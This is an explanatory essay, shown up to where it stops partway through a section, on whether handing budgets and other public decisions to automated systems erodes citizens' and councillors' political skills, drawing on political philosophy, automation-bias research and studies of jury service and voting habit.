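# Do Human Political Skills Atrophy When Decisions Are Delegated to Automated Systems?

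## What political skills are, and what it would mean to lose them

Political skills are the learned abilities people use in governing: judging public questions, deliberating, bargaining, organising, and overseeing those who hold power. Some governments now hand parts of this work to automated systems, and a citizen can ask a chatbot what to think of a bill. The fear that these skills will decline rests largely on an analogy with other occupations. Some pilots, for instance, have lost navigation skills by relying on the flight computer. Nobody has yet followed a population's political skills through years of automated government, so the evidence is indirect and easy to misread without a clear idea of what would count as a loss.

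In an imaginary town, a computer system has drafted the council's annual budget for ten years. It forecasts tax revenue, divides the money among roads, libraries, parks and care for the elderly, and writes a short justification for each line. The councillors read the draft, change a few figures and vote it through. Then the system's supplier goes out of business, and the council has four months to write a budget by itself. The result is late and full of mistakes. The councillors may have forgotten how to govern, but several other things could produce the same bad budget, and they would need quite different remedies.

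### The skills, and who needs them

Lists of political skills vary with the purposes of whoever draws them up. Kirlin (2003), in *The Role of Civic Skills in Fostering Civic Engagement*, reviewed the mostly American research and sorted the skills she found into organisation, communication, collective decision-making and critical thinking. Silvester (2013), in *The Political Skills Framework*, a toolkit for local councillors, named six: local leadership, partnership working, communication, political understanding, scrutiny and challenge, and regulating and monitoring. The two lists overlap a good deal. In the budget case the skills come to roughly this:

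- Judging public questions: working out whether the town can afford a swimming pool, who would benefit, and what would have to give. Everyone needs some of this. Officials need it in detail, citizens only enough to tell whether the councillors have chosen sensibly.
- Deliberating: giving reasons, hearing objections and sometimes changing one's mind. This is daily work for councillors and occasional work for residents who speak at a public hearing.
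- Bargaining, which falls mainly to elected politicians. A councillor who wants the pool must find seven colleagues to vote with her, and something to offer them.
- Organising. Citizens need this more than anyone, because a resident who objects to the closure of a library has no vote in the chamber and must gather other people who object.
- Overseeing: citizens watch councillors, councillors watch officials, and officials watch whatever the town has handed to contractors or machines.

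A skill differs from the act in which people use it, and from the knowledge the act requires. Kirlin takes this point from the political scientists Verba, Schlozman and Brady, who separated the skill of writing a letter from the political act of writing one to a member of Congress. The act also requires knowing the issue and the right person to address. Verba, Schlozman and Brady also found that adults practise these skills in many places outside politics, especially at work but also in churches and voluntary associations. This gives some reason to doubt that the budget system alone could do much damage, because a councillor who no longer bargains over the budget may still bargain in a job as a union official. How far practice carries over between settings is a separate question. The participation hypothesis is the claim that taking part in one civic activity makes later political participation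 more likely.

Democratic capacity is a society's ability to make, check and reverse collective decisions. It is wider than any one person's skill because it lies in citizens, politicians, officials and institutions together. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, observes that citizens delegate lawmaking to representatives, and that this stays democratic only while citizens can understand, criticise and replace those representatives, and organise around them. Nobody has to master everything. A town can manage with several councillors who cannot read a balance sheet, but it is in trouble if none of them can, or if those who can have no way of making their objections count.

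### Four ways to arrive at a bad budget

Delegation means handing a task or decision to another person or a machine. It ranges from taking advice to letting the other person or machine decide alone. Ten years of delegation could have harmed the council in four ways. Its members could have lost political skills through atrophy, failed to acquire them in the first place, lost motivation or confidence, or lost the power to decide. Only the first two are losses of skill.

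Skill atrophy is the decline, through disuse, of an ability a person once had. The council's longest-serving member, who wrote budgets by hand before the system arrived, used to spot an overly optimistic revenue forecast at a glance and no longer does. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes this form of loss as the most straightforward to treat in principle, because the person can resume the practice that the machine displaced. It is also the most visible form, since current performance can be compared with earlier assessments.

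Failure to acquire means that people never learn a skill because a machine has always done the task. A councillor who joined six years ago has never seen a budget drafted from scratch. A refresher course won't help her because she needs to be taught the skill for the first time, preferably by someone who still has it. Once the last experienced councillor and the old finance officer have retired, the town must look for teachers elsewhere. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same concern about firms, where the tasks on which juniors learn are also those most likely to go to AI agents first. In elected bodies, failure to acquire skills may well be a larger problem than the loss of skills people once had. With elections every four years, a decade of automated drafting spans at least two, so many of the members who then have to draft a budget themselves will never have done it before.

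A person who loses motivation or confidence still has the skill. Suppose a third councillor could write a good budget but has come to think of it as the machine's job, or believes she would embarrass herself. She needs a reason to try or some early success, and training her would waste the town's money. In the political science that Kirlin reviews, people need interest, contact with others who are active, and time or money, as well as skills, before they take part.

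People can also lose the power to decide while keeping all their skills. Suppose the by-law that introduced the system also gave a regional board the final say over spending, and nobody reversed the change. The councillors draft competently, but the board rejects each draft until the deadline passes. Training would not help, because the remedy is to change the by-law. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a similar loss of power, using principal-agent theory, the study of what happens when one party acts on another's behalf, to argue that delegation to AI makes it harder for administrative supervisors and citizens to monitor or influence decisions. Its participants only read about AI in government, so the study measured their sense of lost control and did not test whether anyone had become less able.

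These losses can reinforce one another. A council without power has little occasion to practise its political skills, so they may atrophy. Yao describes a cumulative process in which each successful delegation removes another occasion to learn how to govern the next. The argument is conceptual and has no measurements to support it, but it may explain why a town might need several remedies at once.

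Writers in the field disagree about terminology. Deskilling, in the broad sense, is a fall in skill across a workforce or population, whether through atrophy, failure to acquire skills, or a redesign of the work so that it needs less skill. Medical authors tend to use the word more narrowly. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" only for the erosion of an ability already held and "never-skilling" for failure to acquire one. It adds "mis-skilling", in which people learn a machine's errors as if they were good practice. A councillor would be mis-skilled if she learned from a machine's faulty drafts that one-off reserves can pay for permanent salaries, even if she could write a budget fluently.

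### How much the machine does

The effect of delegation on practice depends on how much people hand over, which engineers have long described with graded scales. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) reasoned that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, so they offered a framework for choosing which functions to automate and to what extent. For politics, a coarse scale is enough, in which the system gives advice, writes a draft or makes the decision.

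When the machine only gives advice, people still write the budget, but the finance officer asks it for a forecast, or a councillor asks it whether the pool is good value. They lose practice in finding and weighing information. Relying on the machine in this way is a form of cognitive offloading, the use of an external tool to reduce one's own mental effort. Most offloading, such as writing a shopping list, does no harm. The worry in politics is that people may offload the judgment itself. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who let a language model form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and weaker independent reasoning.

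When a machine writes a draft for approval, as in the council's case, councillors lose practice at starting a budget themselves. Starting one involves deciding which questions the budget must address, which options to include and what to offer the other party first, and much of the bargaining happens before any draft exists. Councillors still scrutinise the draft, and their scrutiny could even improve because they now have more time for it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a similar shift as one possible path for doctors, whose core skill might move from memorising to checking and overseeing what the machine produces. It lists deskilling as another.

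If the machine decides, councillors stop deliberating and voting on the matter, and they no longer have to defend the outcome to voters as their own choice. Citizens lose practice too, because there is less point in lobbying a councillor who did not choose. Citizens could also delegate their own decisions to the same degree. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that would be trained to reflect their opinions and values and would vote on every bill. This is meant to restore direct democracy, so that citizens' views count on each law and not only at elections every few years. But citizens would no longer practise judging bills, and would only instruct the agent and perhaps check on it.

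Councillors who sign every draft unread have delegated the decision, even if the standing orders say the decision is theirs. The loss of skill can be narrower than the formal arrangement suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a machine may always take over the same type of task first, so that one narrow skill suffers while related skills stay in use. The council might forget how to forecast revenue but remain very good at negotiating.

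### Errors while the machine is running

Some failures that look like lost skill are actually failures of attention. Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system because it usually works. For example, a council's automated budget draft omits the annual payment into the flood-defence fund, and nobody notices because the previous nine drafts were fine. Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation, or assuming all is well when it raises no warning, despite other available evidence. For example, councillors close a library because the draft says it has too few visitors, even though they have the librarian's own count showing plenty.

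Researchers do not entirely agree on where complacency ends and automation bias begins. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, studied the first failure after a long run of correct performance, and links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes errors of both omission and commission to automation bias, and treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping products of how people direct their attention. It found both phenomena in experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

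A council that has kept all its skills can still pass a bad budget while using an automated system. More practice at writing budgets, which is the cure for atrophy, may not make councillors better at monitoring the system. A councillor who misses an error in the flood-defence budget may have been inattentive or may no longer know what a budget should contain, and her vote doesn't show which.

### The test: performance without the machine

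Telling these apart requires measuring unassisted performance, which is how well a person does a task after the machine's help has been removed. To test for a loss of skill, researchers can compare this with the same people's performance before they delegated, or with that of similar people who never did. Either comparison can be used for atrophy, but only the second works for failure to acquire, because someone who never learned the skill has no earlier score. For the council, this means finding a similar town that kept writing its own budgets, which is hard because towns that buy such systems may have had weaker finance departments to begin with.

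Good results with the system running cannot replace this test, because the council's ten years of acceptable budgets show only that the council and the system could produce them together. Even an unassisted trial can overstate people's skills if the task is too familiar, since a council could pass by copying last year's budget. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) hypothesizes that long reliance leaves routine performance acceptable but weakens the skills needed to adapt, so the damage appears only when conditions change. A fairer trial would ask the council to budget for a year in which the town's largest employer has closed.

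The greater difficulty is that politics has no agreed measure of success. One party will praise a budget for cutting taxes, and another will condemn it for the same reason. Results arrive years later and depend heavily on the wider economy. Practitioners have no common measure of skill either. The Local Government Association, which represents councils in England, invites councillors to mark each skill as a strength or an area for development, or to rate themselves from zero to ten, and advises that there is "no single correct way" to use its framework. Researchers have done only a little better. In the survey behind much of the work Kirlin reviews, interviewers asked whether people had written a letter, given a speech or chaired a meeting in the previous six months, but did not find out how well they had done it. The closest thing to a test of ability was a ten-word vocabulary quiz.

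Researchers can score some political skills if they define the task narrowly. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had 44 students draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, with the aim of winning broad support. They screened out invalid entries and scored the rest for specificity, justification and acknowledgement of other people's views. Scorers can use such a rubric to judge the quality of an attempt at consensus without sharing its politics. However, the students had the software in front of them as they wrote, so the scores do not measure unassisted performance. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would need to add a second task done without the software.

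Lacking such scores, researchers often fall back on turnout and on internal political efficacy, which is a person's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it competently. Turnout is easy to count and records of it go back a long way, but it measures what people do rather than what they are able to do, and voting demands little of the skills listed above. Turnout can rise because of a bitter quarrel over a library, or fall because an election is uncontested, without any change in people's abilities. People can also have skills they don't use. Kirlin cites work by Djupe and Grant on American churches which suggests that congregations may teach civic skills while their religious traditions influence whether members use them in politics. If turnout fell after the town automated its budget, that would be a sign that residents were practising their skills less, which might lead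 to atrophy, but it would not show that atrophy had begun.

Internal political efficacy, people's belief in their own political competence, is closer to the subject. Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991), in *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*, tested four questions on American respondents and found that they measure a single concept, distinct from political trust and from external efficacy, the belief that the authorities respond to citizens. There is some reason to take the answers seriously. *How Internal Political Efficacy Translates Political Knowledge Into Political Participation*, which draws on German election surveys, found that people who know more about politics tend to feel more competent, and that this feeling partly explains why they participate more. But the scale measures belief in one's ability, and that belief can be wrong. A councillor who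 has approved ten budgets in a row without trouble may rate her competence very highly just before she has to write one herself. A steady efficacy score after years of delegation would therefore be weak evidence that people still had the skill, and a falling score might mean only that they had lost confidence.

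## The philosophical argument that governing is learned by doing

With no measurements of political skill under automated government, the main reason to expect a decline is an argument much older than computers. Its parts come from several writers, and put together they run as follows:

1. People form political judgment by practising it.
2. The practice forms judgment only if those who practise are responsible for the consequences.
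3. Delegating public decisions to machines removes that practice.
4. Therefore, delegating public decisions to machines erodes political judgment.

The argument has two gaps. It would explain why people fail to acquire political judgment, but atrophy happens only if judgment fades with disuse, and none of the premises covers that. It also assumes, without support, that people get no equivalent practice elsewhere, such as at work.

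### Judgment comes from practice

The first premise comes from Aristotle, who, as Russell (2023) explains, treats acquiring a virtue in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* as one case of getting better at something through practice and training. People learn to build by building and to play an instrument by playing it, and they become just by acting justly. The virtue that matters most for politics is *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle remarks that a young person can master geometry but not practical wisdom, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases, which become familiar only through experience.

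In the *Politics*, Aristotle applies the idea to citizens, who rule and are ruled in turn. They learn to command by first obeying, as a cavalry officer does. He adds that practical wisdom is the one virtue peculiar to the ruler, while the ruled need only correct opinions. Someone who is always governed might therefore hold sensible views about taxation without ever exercising political judgment.

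*Politics Cannot be Simulated*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for AI developers, takes classical Athens as its model. The Assembly met about forty times a year to decide matters like war, taxes and grain imports. A lottery filled the Council of Five Hundred, so most male citizens spent a year helping to run the state. A few professional administrators would have been quicker, but according to the essay, the Athenians accepted the delay because the system was meant to produce citizens.

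That motive is hard to verify, since a lottery also keeps power away from any one faction. The results were also mixed. Only about 30,000 of the 250,000 to 300,000 inhabitants had political rights. Those citizens had plenty of practice at governing, yet they executed their own generals after the battle of Arginusae and voted to destroy the rebel city of Mytilene, though they changed their minds the next day. Aristotle's account allows for this. He says that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why people need teachers. Practice without correction may only reinforce bad habits.

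Aristotle says much less about forgetting. A passage in Book I suggests that people do not forget how to act virtuously because those who live well do so continuously, which would imply that a long break is dangerous. But this is only a remark, and it gives no way to estimate how quickly a retired councillor's judgment declines.

### Why responsibility matters

Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, thought people practised politics in local institutions. In *Democracy in America* he likened town meetings to primary schools. New England townspeople voted on their own roads, chose neighbours to see to the work, and then had to use the roads. He valued juries for a similar reason. As Cosmos Institute notes, he thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but believed they taught each juror "not to recoil before the responsibility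 of his own actions". Political scientists have since tested a version of this claim by studying voter turnout among American jurors.

Tocqueville used France as his example of what happens without practice in self-government. The monarchy had brought local affairs under central control, abolished most provincial assemblies and suppressed the guilds and associations in which people had managed things together. When the revolution came, the French had to govern themselves after generations of not doing so. This is weak evidence, because France and New England also differed in wealth, religion, land ownership and much else, and any of these might explain why one revolution went worse than the other.

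Mill explained more clearly how this schooling works. *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) describes a private citizen who takes a turn at a public function, such as sitting on a jury or holding a parish office. The citizen has "to weigh interests not his own" and, when claims conflict, must follow some rule other than his own preferences. Other people are waiting for his decision and will want to know the reasons for it. Mill thought this education was part of the purpose of government, and he judged a government both by how well it managed public business and by how it affected the minds and characters of the people it governed.

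In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), Pateman applied the argument to the workplace, because most adults spend their days there and most of them take orders. She distinguished three kinds of participation. In full participation, everyone has equal power over the outcome. In partial participation, workers can influence a decision, but managers make it. In pseudo-participation, managers invite discussion of a decision they have already made so that workers will accept it more readily. A public hearing on a budget that an automated system had already finalised would be pseudo-participation, even if many residents attended.

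Some of Pateman's evidence came from Almond and Verba's survey of five countries, in which people who had a say in decisions at work tended to feel more competent in politics. But the confidence could have come first, because confident people are more likely to speak up at work. The survey also measured how competent people felt (their internal political efficacy), not how skilled they were, so it cannot show that having a say made anyone more able.

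Responsibility should help people learn, because those who must live with a decision find out when it was wrong and have a reason to try hard beforehand. But the premise that responsibility is necessary for learning appears too strong, since law students seem to learn something from moot courts, whose rulings have no legal effect. A weaker premise, that people learn more when something depends on the result, is more plausible and still supports a weaker version of the conclusion.

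### What delegation to machines removes

Tocqueville thought that a people could lose the practice of governing itself without any violence. In the second volume of *Democracy in America*, he imagined a mild and far-sighted administration that looks after its citizens' affairs so thoroughly that it "compresses, enervates, extinguishes, and stupefies a people". Mill imagined a despot of superhuman ability who manages everything well, and concluded that people under him would become passive, with no reason to think about public matters because their thinking would change nothing. The argument applies to any administrator, human or machine, that is competent, benevolent and always available.

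*The Threat of Algocracy*, by Danaher, makes a related argument about computers. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people can take part, whether or not a human approves the result. He argues that people must be able to participate in and understand public decisions for those decisions to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. This reduces waste but puts unrelated products side by side. The workers know what the system is for, but they cannot find items unless the software plots a route, so they could not run the warehouse without it.

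Danaher's conclusion is about legitimacy and doesn't depend on anyone becoming less able. A town that installed an incomprehensible budget system could lose legitimacy immediately, even with every councillor as capable as before. But combined with Aristotle's premise, Danaher's argument implies a later loss of skill. People shut out of decisions get no practice at making them, and after some years they might be unable to take the decisions back.

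Danaher also gives a reason to doubt that a formal partnership with the machine would prevent this. Drawing on a 2013 book by the economist Tyler Cowen, he reports that top-ranked chess players could handicap human-computer teams because they second-guessed the computer too often. If a team does better when the human defers to the computer, the human has little left to practise.

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argues directly about soldiers' skills. She uses the term moral deskilling, which Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, defines as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. A common answer to worries about autonomous weapons is to keep a human supervisor who can veto an attack. Vallor objects that supervisors are fit to overrule such decisions only if they are expert in making them. People become expert by making many of these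 decisions, learning from the results and taking correction from experts, so nobody gets this training once machines make the decisions.

Some of Vallor's argument applies only to the battlefield, where a weapons operator may have a fraction of a second to use the veto and may be watching dozens of drones at once, whereas a council has weeks to read a budget. But her point about how supervisors are trained also applies to a finance officer who approves automated forecasts. She doubts that software engineers could supply the skill for everyone else, since people don't acquire it by reading ethics textbooks. She also doubts that simulations have enough "moral gravity" to replace real cases. But she doesn't think deskilling is inevitable. She says that whether a technology causes it is an empirical question that depends on how people use it, and that a system that gave soldiers feedback on their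 own decisions might even improve their judgment.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disagrees with Vallor about where the damage occurs. He argues that technological change is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. If the town closes its finance department after buying the budget system, the remaining staff may be as conscientious and astute as ever, but the council can no longer check a forecast because nobody has that job. Reopening the department would help more than a course in practical wisdom. The two accounts are compatible, since the closure would also remove the jobs in which future finance officers would have learned their skills.

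An essay from the Cosmos Institute comes closest to stating the whole argument as it applies to AI and democracy. It distinguishes two purposes of civic life. One is to aggregate citizens' preferences into decisions, and the other is to form citizens, who become better able to govern by taking part. The essay argues that current projects in AI and democracy serve the first purpose. They summarise public comments, generate statements that most people can endorse, predict how a citizen would vote so that software can vote for her, or chair an online discussion. Even a perfectly accurate cluster analysis of a thousand people's opinions gives none of them any experience of governing.

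The essay then argues that no AI system, however well designed, could form citizens, because formation consists of being responsible for consequences alongside other people whose lives are tied to one's own. If that is what formation is, the conclusion follows almost by definition. A citizen cannot learn from responsibility that a chatbot bears for her. But this doesn't show that software gets in the way when citizens bear the responsibility themselves. If twelve residents use a language model to translate planning documents before deciding whether to close a library, they still have to face their neighbours afterwards. The essay allows for such uses as ways to make civic work easier to start.

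Yang, in *Against Moral Deference*, goes further and argues that artificial moral agents (AI systems that make moral judgments) could help people develop practical wisdom under the right accountability structure. The premise about lost practice is therefore strong when a machine makes the decision, but weak when it explains a document to someone who then has to decide for herself.

### Citizens with little skill to lose

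Many political scientists would say that most citizens never had the political skills that automation is supposed to erode. Schumpeter wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the typical citizen reasons about politics in ways he would find childish in his own business. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Bartels gathered evidence that people vote largely out of group loyalty and punish governments for droughts and floods. If this is right, handing public decisions to machines would leave most citizens about as skilled as they are now.

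Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) is a stronger challenge to the argument because it disputes the premise that practice improves judgment. Brennan contends that political participation tends to make people worse by turning the indifferent into partisans who follow politics the way fans follow a football team. He cites the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that people who regularly discuss politics with those they disagree with are less likely to take part. The activists with the most practice may therefore hear opposing views least often.

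Schumpeter's explanation of why citizens reason badly about politics helps the defenders of civic formation. He thought that citizens reason badly because little depends on any one person's conclusions, and that without direct responsibility they stay ignorant however much information they receive. Tocqueville would have agreed, but he favored a different remedy. Schumpeter wanted voters to leave government to the politicians they had elected, while Tocqueville wanted them to run their own townships.

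Brennan's objection is a good reason to narrow the premise to the claim that certain kinds of practice form judgment. Campaigning for a party may well be practice at being unfair to opponents. Juries and town meetings differ because members must reach a decision with people they did not choose. Voting every few years is probably not the kind of practice that forms judgment.

The objection is also about averages. Even if most people have little political skill, some councillors, union negotiators, campaigners and officials can have a lot, and automated government would take practice away from the councillors and officials first. Defenders sometimes add that citizens are unskilled today because earlier delegation deprived them of practice. Cosmos Institute leans this way when it says that aggregation has eclipsed formation since Mill's time. This might be true, but if both high and low levels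 of skill are taken to support the argument, it needs independent evidence, such as a comparison of places that gained or lost self-government at different times.

### Representatives already decide nearly everything

Citizens of large democracies have already handed lawmaking, budgets and foreign policy to elected representatives. Madison recommended this in the *Federalist* papers, arguing that an elected body would refine the public's views, and the arrangement does not require citizens to be especially good at politics. Someone who votes once every four years gets the same practice at politics whether the finance minister's forecasts come from forty economists or a computer.

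Danaher considers a version of this objection, that people already defer to experts they don't understand. He replies that such deference is a compromise, not an ideal, and that data-mining could widen the gap between experts and everyone else. His first point is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the compromise has worked fairly well.

A better reply is that when citizens delegate to representatives, someone still gets practice at governing, whereas when a council delegates to a machine, perhaps no one does. Representatives get better at judging and bargaining by doing it, so the skill stays somewhere in the society. Voters who dislike the present council can elect a new one from people who learned politics in parties, unions and residents' associations. Citizens also get practice from dealing with representatives, because a resident can question a councillor, lobby her, organise against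 her or stand for her seat.

Even so, the objection is right that politicians and officials have the most to lose, and ordinary citizens rather less. Tocqueville would have thought the danger to citizens more serious. He doubted that occasional elections could save people who depended on a central power for everything else, since those who had given up the habit of governing themselves would struggle to choose good governors.

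### Time for larger questions

Perhaps councillors should welcome losing some practice. Much of budgeting is arithmetic and formatting, and a council freed from this work could spend the time debating what sort of town it wants to be. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* treats judgment as a finite resource, which would make it wasteful to use it up on spreadsheets. Vallor concedes that computers have so far caused about as much upskilling as deskilling, by freeing office workers from filing and copying. Yao points out that most people no longer calculate with logarithm tables, and nobody thinks they are less capable citizens for it.

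Yao's own distinction limits this objection. A task can become obsolete while what people learned by doing it is still needed, so it matters whether the task only yielded a product or also taught judgment. Adding up the parks budget probably only yielded a total. Deciding which line to cut when the total was too high also taught judgment, because councillors discovered that they could not keep their promises to both pensioners and parents. A council that debates the town's future without ever facing such conflicts may agree on a vision but fail to produce a budget.

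There is also no guarantee that people will keep the higher-level work. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor accepts that automation has historically created new fields where people could develop expertise, but she argues that present technical, political and economic conditions may break the pattern. Machine expertise, or something that looks like it, will be a tempting substitute in the new fields too. The company that sells the town its budget system would presumably also sell it a module that drafts the ten-year vision. Whether the objection holds for a given council depends on what its members did with the hours they saved.

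### If machines govern better

Finally, if automated systems make better decisions than politicians, keeping politicians in practice would harm other people. Danaher, who is no enthusiast for such systems, notes that algorithms already predict better than human experts in certain fields, can search financial records for tax evasion without getting tired, and, if designed carefully, may be less prone to the implicit biases that lead officials to treat minorities unfairly. A family that lost its place in a care home because the council did its own calculations to stay in practice would have good reason to complain.

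One might answer that machines will never have practical wisdom. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* argues that nobody could write down the human abilities in question as rules, because if anyone could, programmers would probably have put them into the systems already. This argument is weak, because language models have learned a great deal that nobody ever wrote down as a rule. Yao makes a safer argument, which grants that a machine could carry out any task flawlessly once people have set the goal. As he puts it, an accurate map does not choose the destination. A city must still decide whether its streets should favour traffic flow, pedestrian safety or lower emissions, because a machine's skill at achieving a goal does not make it the right goal.

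If people still have to choose the goals, they need some political skill. How much they need, and how many of them need it, depends on why the skill is valuable, and there are three distinct reasons to value it.

The first reason is that governing together may be part of a good life. Aristotle held this view, and Vallor offers a modern analogy in handicraft. She says it would be regrettable if human beings could no longer make any beautiful or useful objects, even if machines could supply them all. Someone who values political skill in this way needs it to be widespread, because one resident's practice adds nothing to the life of another who has none. The skill need not be of a very high standard, and running a sports club or a tenants' association might be enough. This is the only one of the three reasons that would still fully apply if a machine governed perfectly. It is also the easiest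 to reject, because plenty of people live well without politics and many liberals think the state should not promote one idea of the good life over others.

Political skill may also be valuable because people need it to hold power to account. Somebody sets the machine's goals, pays for it and benefits from what it does, and everyone else needs to be able to tell when those goals differ from their own. Danaher argues that citizens need to understand more than a system's general rationale, because they must be able to scrutinise the factors behind its decisions, but they don't need to follow the code. Yao would spread the capacity among affected people, who could ask for reasons and challenge a decision, and officials, lawyers and caseworkers, who could exercise independent judgment on their behalf. Accountability therefore requires a little skill from many people and much more from some. The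 skilled people must also include those whose interests are at stake, since tenants may not learn of a rent increase until it takes effect if only homeowners can read the budget.

The third reason to keep these skills is that the automated system might fail. If the supplier goes bankrupt, or the system starts making errors that nobody can trace, someone has to write the budget by hand. That person must be highly skilled and in practice, but only a few such people are needed. Fifty towns could perhaps share a team of a dozen. Vallor observes that armies have always managed with some commanding officers who lack moral expertise, but that the danger of catastrophe rises sharply when nobody in the chain of command has any. How much human backup is worthwhile depends on how likely a failure is and how long it would last. A supplier's bankruptcy might give a town one bad year, while a gradual disempowerment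 of the whole population might be impossible to reverse. The case for keeping a backup weakens as machines become more reliable, and it would disappear for a machine that could never fail.

In a town of 20,000 people, the good-life argument concerns everyone. Accountability might need a few hundred residents who follow the council closely and several thousand who can judge whether those few hundred are making sound arguments. Insurance needs about a dozen experts who could rescue the budget. These figures are guesses, but the differences between them matter because a town can meet one need and miss the others. The dozen experts would not make the council accountable. Unless other people can check their work, they would amount to what Danaher, borrowing from the philosopher David Estlund, calls an epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Lively citizens' assemblies with no say over spending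 might improve many residents' lives but leave nobody able to draft a budget in four months.

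## Natural experiments on gaining and losing self-government

If people learn to govern by governing, places that gain or lose self-government should differ visibly from places that don't. But places seldom gain or lose it by chance. A town that comes under an outside administrator usually had problems already, and people who volunteer for public work usually liked politics to begin with. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one group's situation and leaves a similar group's alone. None of the events below involved machines, but in some of them unelected administrators replaced elected councils, and residents lose much the same practice whether a commissioner or a computer makes the decisions.

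### Jury service

Tocqueville's belief that juries educate citizens is one of the few parts of the philosophical argument that researchers have tested on a large scale. In *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), Gastil, Deess and colleagues collected the names of 13,237 people who had sat in a jury box in eight American counties and matched 8,614 of them to voting records. The typical juror's records covered about five years of elections before the trial and five after.

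Jury service is a good test of the participation hypothesis because it is compulsory. If campaign volunteers vote more often than other people, the campaign may have drawn them into politics, or they may have volunteered because they were already interested. Jurors come because a court summons them. Lawyers and judges then send some of them home, so those who end up on a jury may still be unusual. Gastil and colleagues therefore compared jurors with other jurors. Their control group was jurors whose trial began but ended before they could deliberate, for example because the judge declared a mistrial or the two sides settled. Such events have little to do with who is on the jury. They compared this group with jurors who reached a verdict, those who deadlocked on at least one charge, those who saw the defendant change his plea to guilty, and alternates, who sit through the trial as substitutes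 but don't deliberate.

Turnout rose only among jurors who had voted in fewer than half of the elections before their service and who deliberated in a criminal trial. Their later turnout was about 4 percentage points higher if they reached a verdict and about 7 points higher if they deadlocked. Each additional charge they considered added roughly one point. The deadlocked juries had also deliberated for longer, nine hours on average compared with three and a half. Gastil and colleagues found no reliable effect on frequent voters, civil jurors, or jurors who never deliberated. They excluded people who had never voted, so the result doesn't cover that group.

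The alternates help test Mill's claim that responsibility is what educates, because they hear the same evidence as the other jurors but don't have to decide anything. If watching a trial were enough, their turnout should have risen as well. The estimated increase was about 2 points for alternates and 4 points for jurors who reached a verdict, but each figure could be off by several points in either direction, so the results don't settle the question. The effect of reaching a verdict also passes only the lenient standard the researchers used, which accepted a result if luck had less than a 10 percent chance of producing it in the direction they had predicted. They justified this standard on the ground that they were partly repeating an earlier pilot study, which had found an increase of 7.7 points.

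Another study, of jurors in and around Seattle, makes the finding more credible. Deliberation again raised turnout by 4 to 5 points among infrequent voters, and this time the researchers could adjust for age, education and party membership. But the voting records stopped in November 2004, less than nine months after the first of these trials, so they don't show how long the effect lasted. Together, the three sets of data suggest the effect is probably real but small.

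It is much less clear that the jurors became more skilled. Voting requires little skill, and other findings suggest a stronger sense of duty. Gastil and colleagues interviewed twelve jurors, nine of whom connected jury service with voting, generally as two responsibilities of a citizen. *Another Reason to Embrace Jury Duty* (Joseph, 2011), an article based on an interview with Gastil, reports that jurors tended to become more engaged when the judge had thanked them. The quality of the deliberation made little difference to most jurors, according to the article, although it mattered a great deal to those who described themselves as homemakers. If jurors were learning to reason about public questions, good deliberation should have taught them more than bad deliberation.

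### Whether voting is a habit

The jury study covers only people who happened to serve, whereas nearly every adult can vote. If voting once makes people more likely to vote again, then ordinary elections are also a form of practice, and losing them would do some damage. Political scientists and economists often describe the decision to vote with a simple inequality. A person votes if

pB + D − C > 0

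where p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is what she gains if her side wins, D is the satisfaction she gets from voting itself, and C is the cost in time and trouble. Someone who votes in every election may have formed a habit, which would mean that voting in the past has raised her D. Or her D may always have been high. To tell the difference, researchers need something that changes the cost of voting on one election day and has no direct effect on the next.

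In *Habit Formation in Voting*, Fujiwara, Meng and Vogl (2016) matched daily rainfall to turnout in 3,108 counties at American presidential elections from 1952 to 2012. Each millimetre of rain on election day reduced turnout by 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points. For every point of turnout that a county lost to rain at one election, it lost another 0.6 to 1.0 points at the next, four years later. Rain on other days in the two weeks before and after an election had no such effect, as one would expect if rain reduces turnout by keeping people away from the polls.

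This is a surprisingly strong habit. At the upper end of the range, rain on one election day would reduce a county's turnout by as much four years later as it did on the day. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that part of the effect is social, because people who voted talk to their neighbours about it, and they estimate that this could multiply the effect of individual habit by up to 1.7. An experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, produced a lower figure. Researchers canvassed randomly chosen residents before the 1998 election, and about half of the resulting increase in turnout carried over to the local election a year later. But the canvassers had appealed to civic duty, among other things, and residents may have remembered the message rather than formed a habit.

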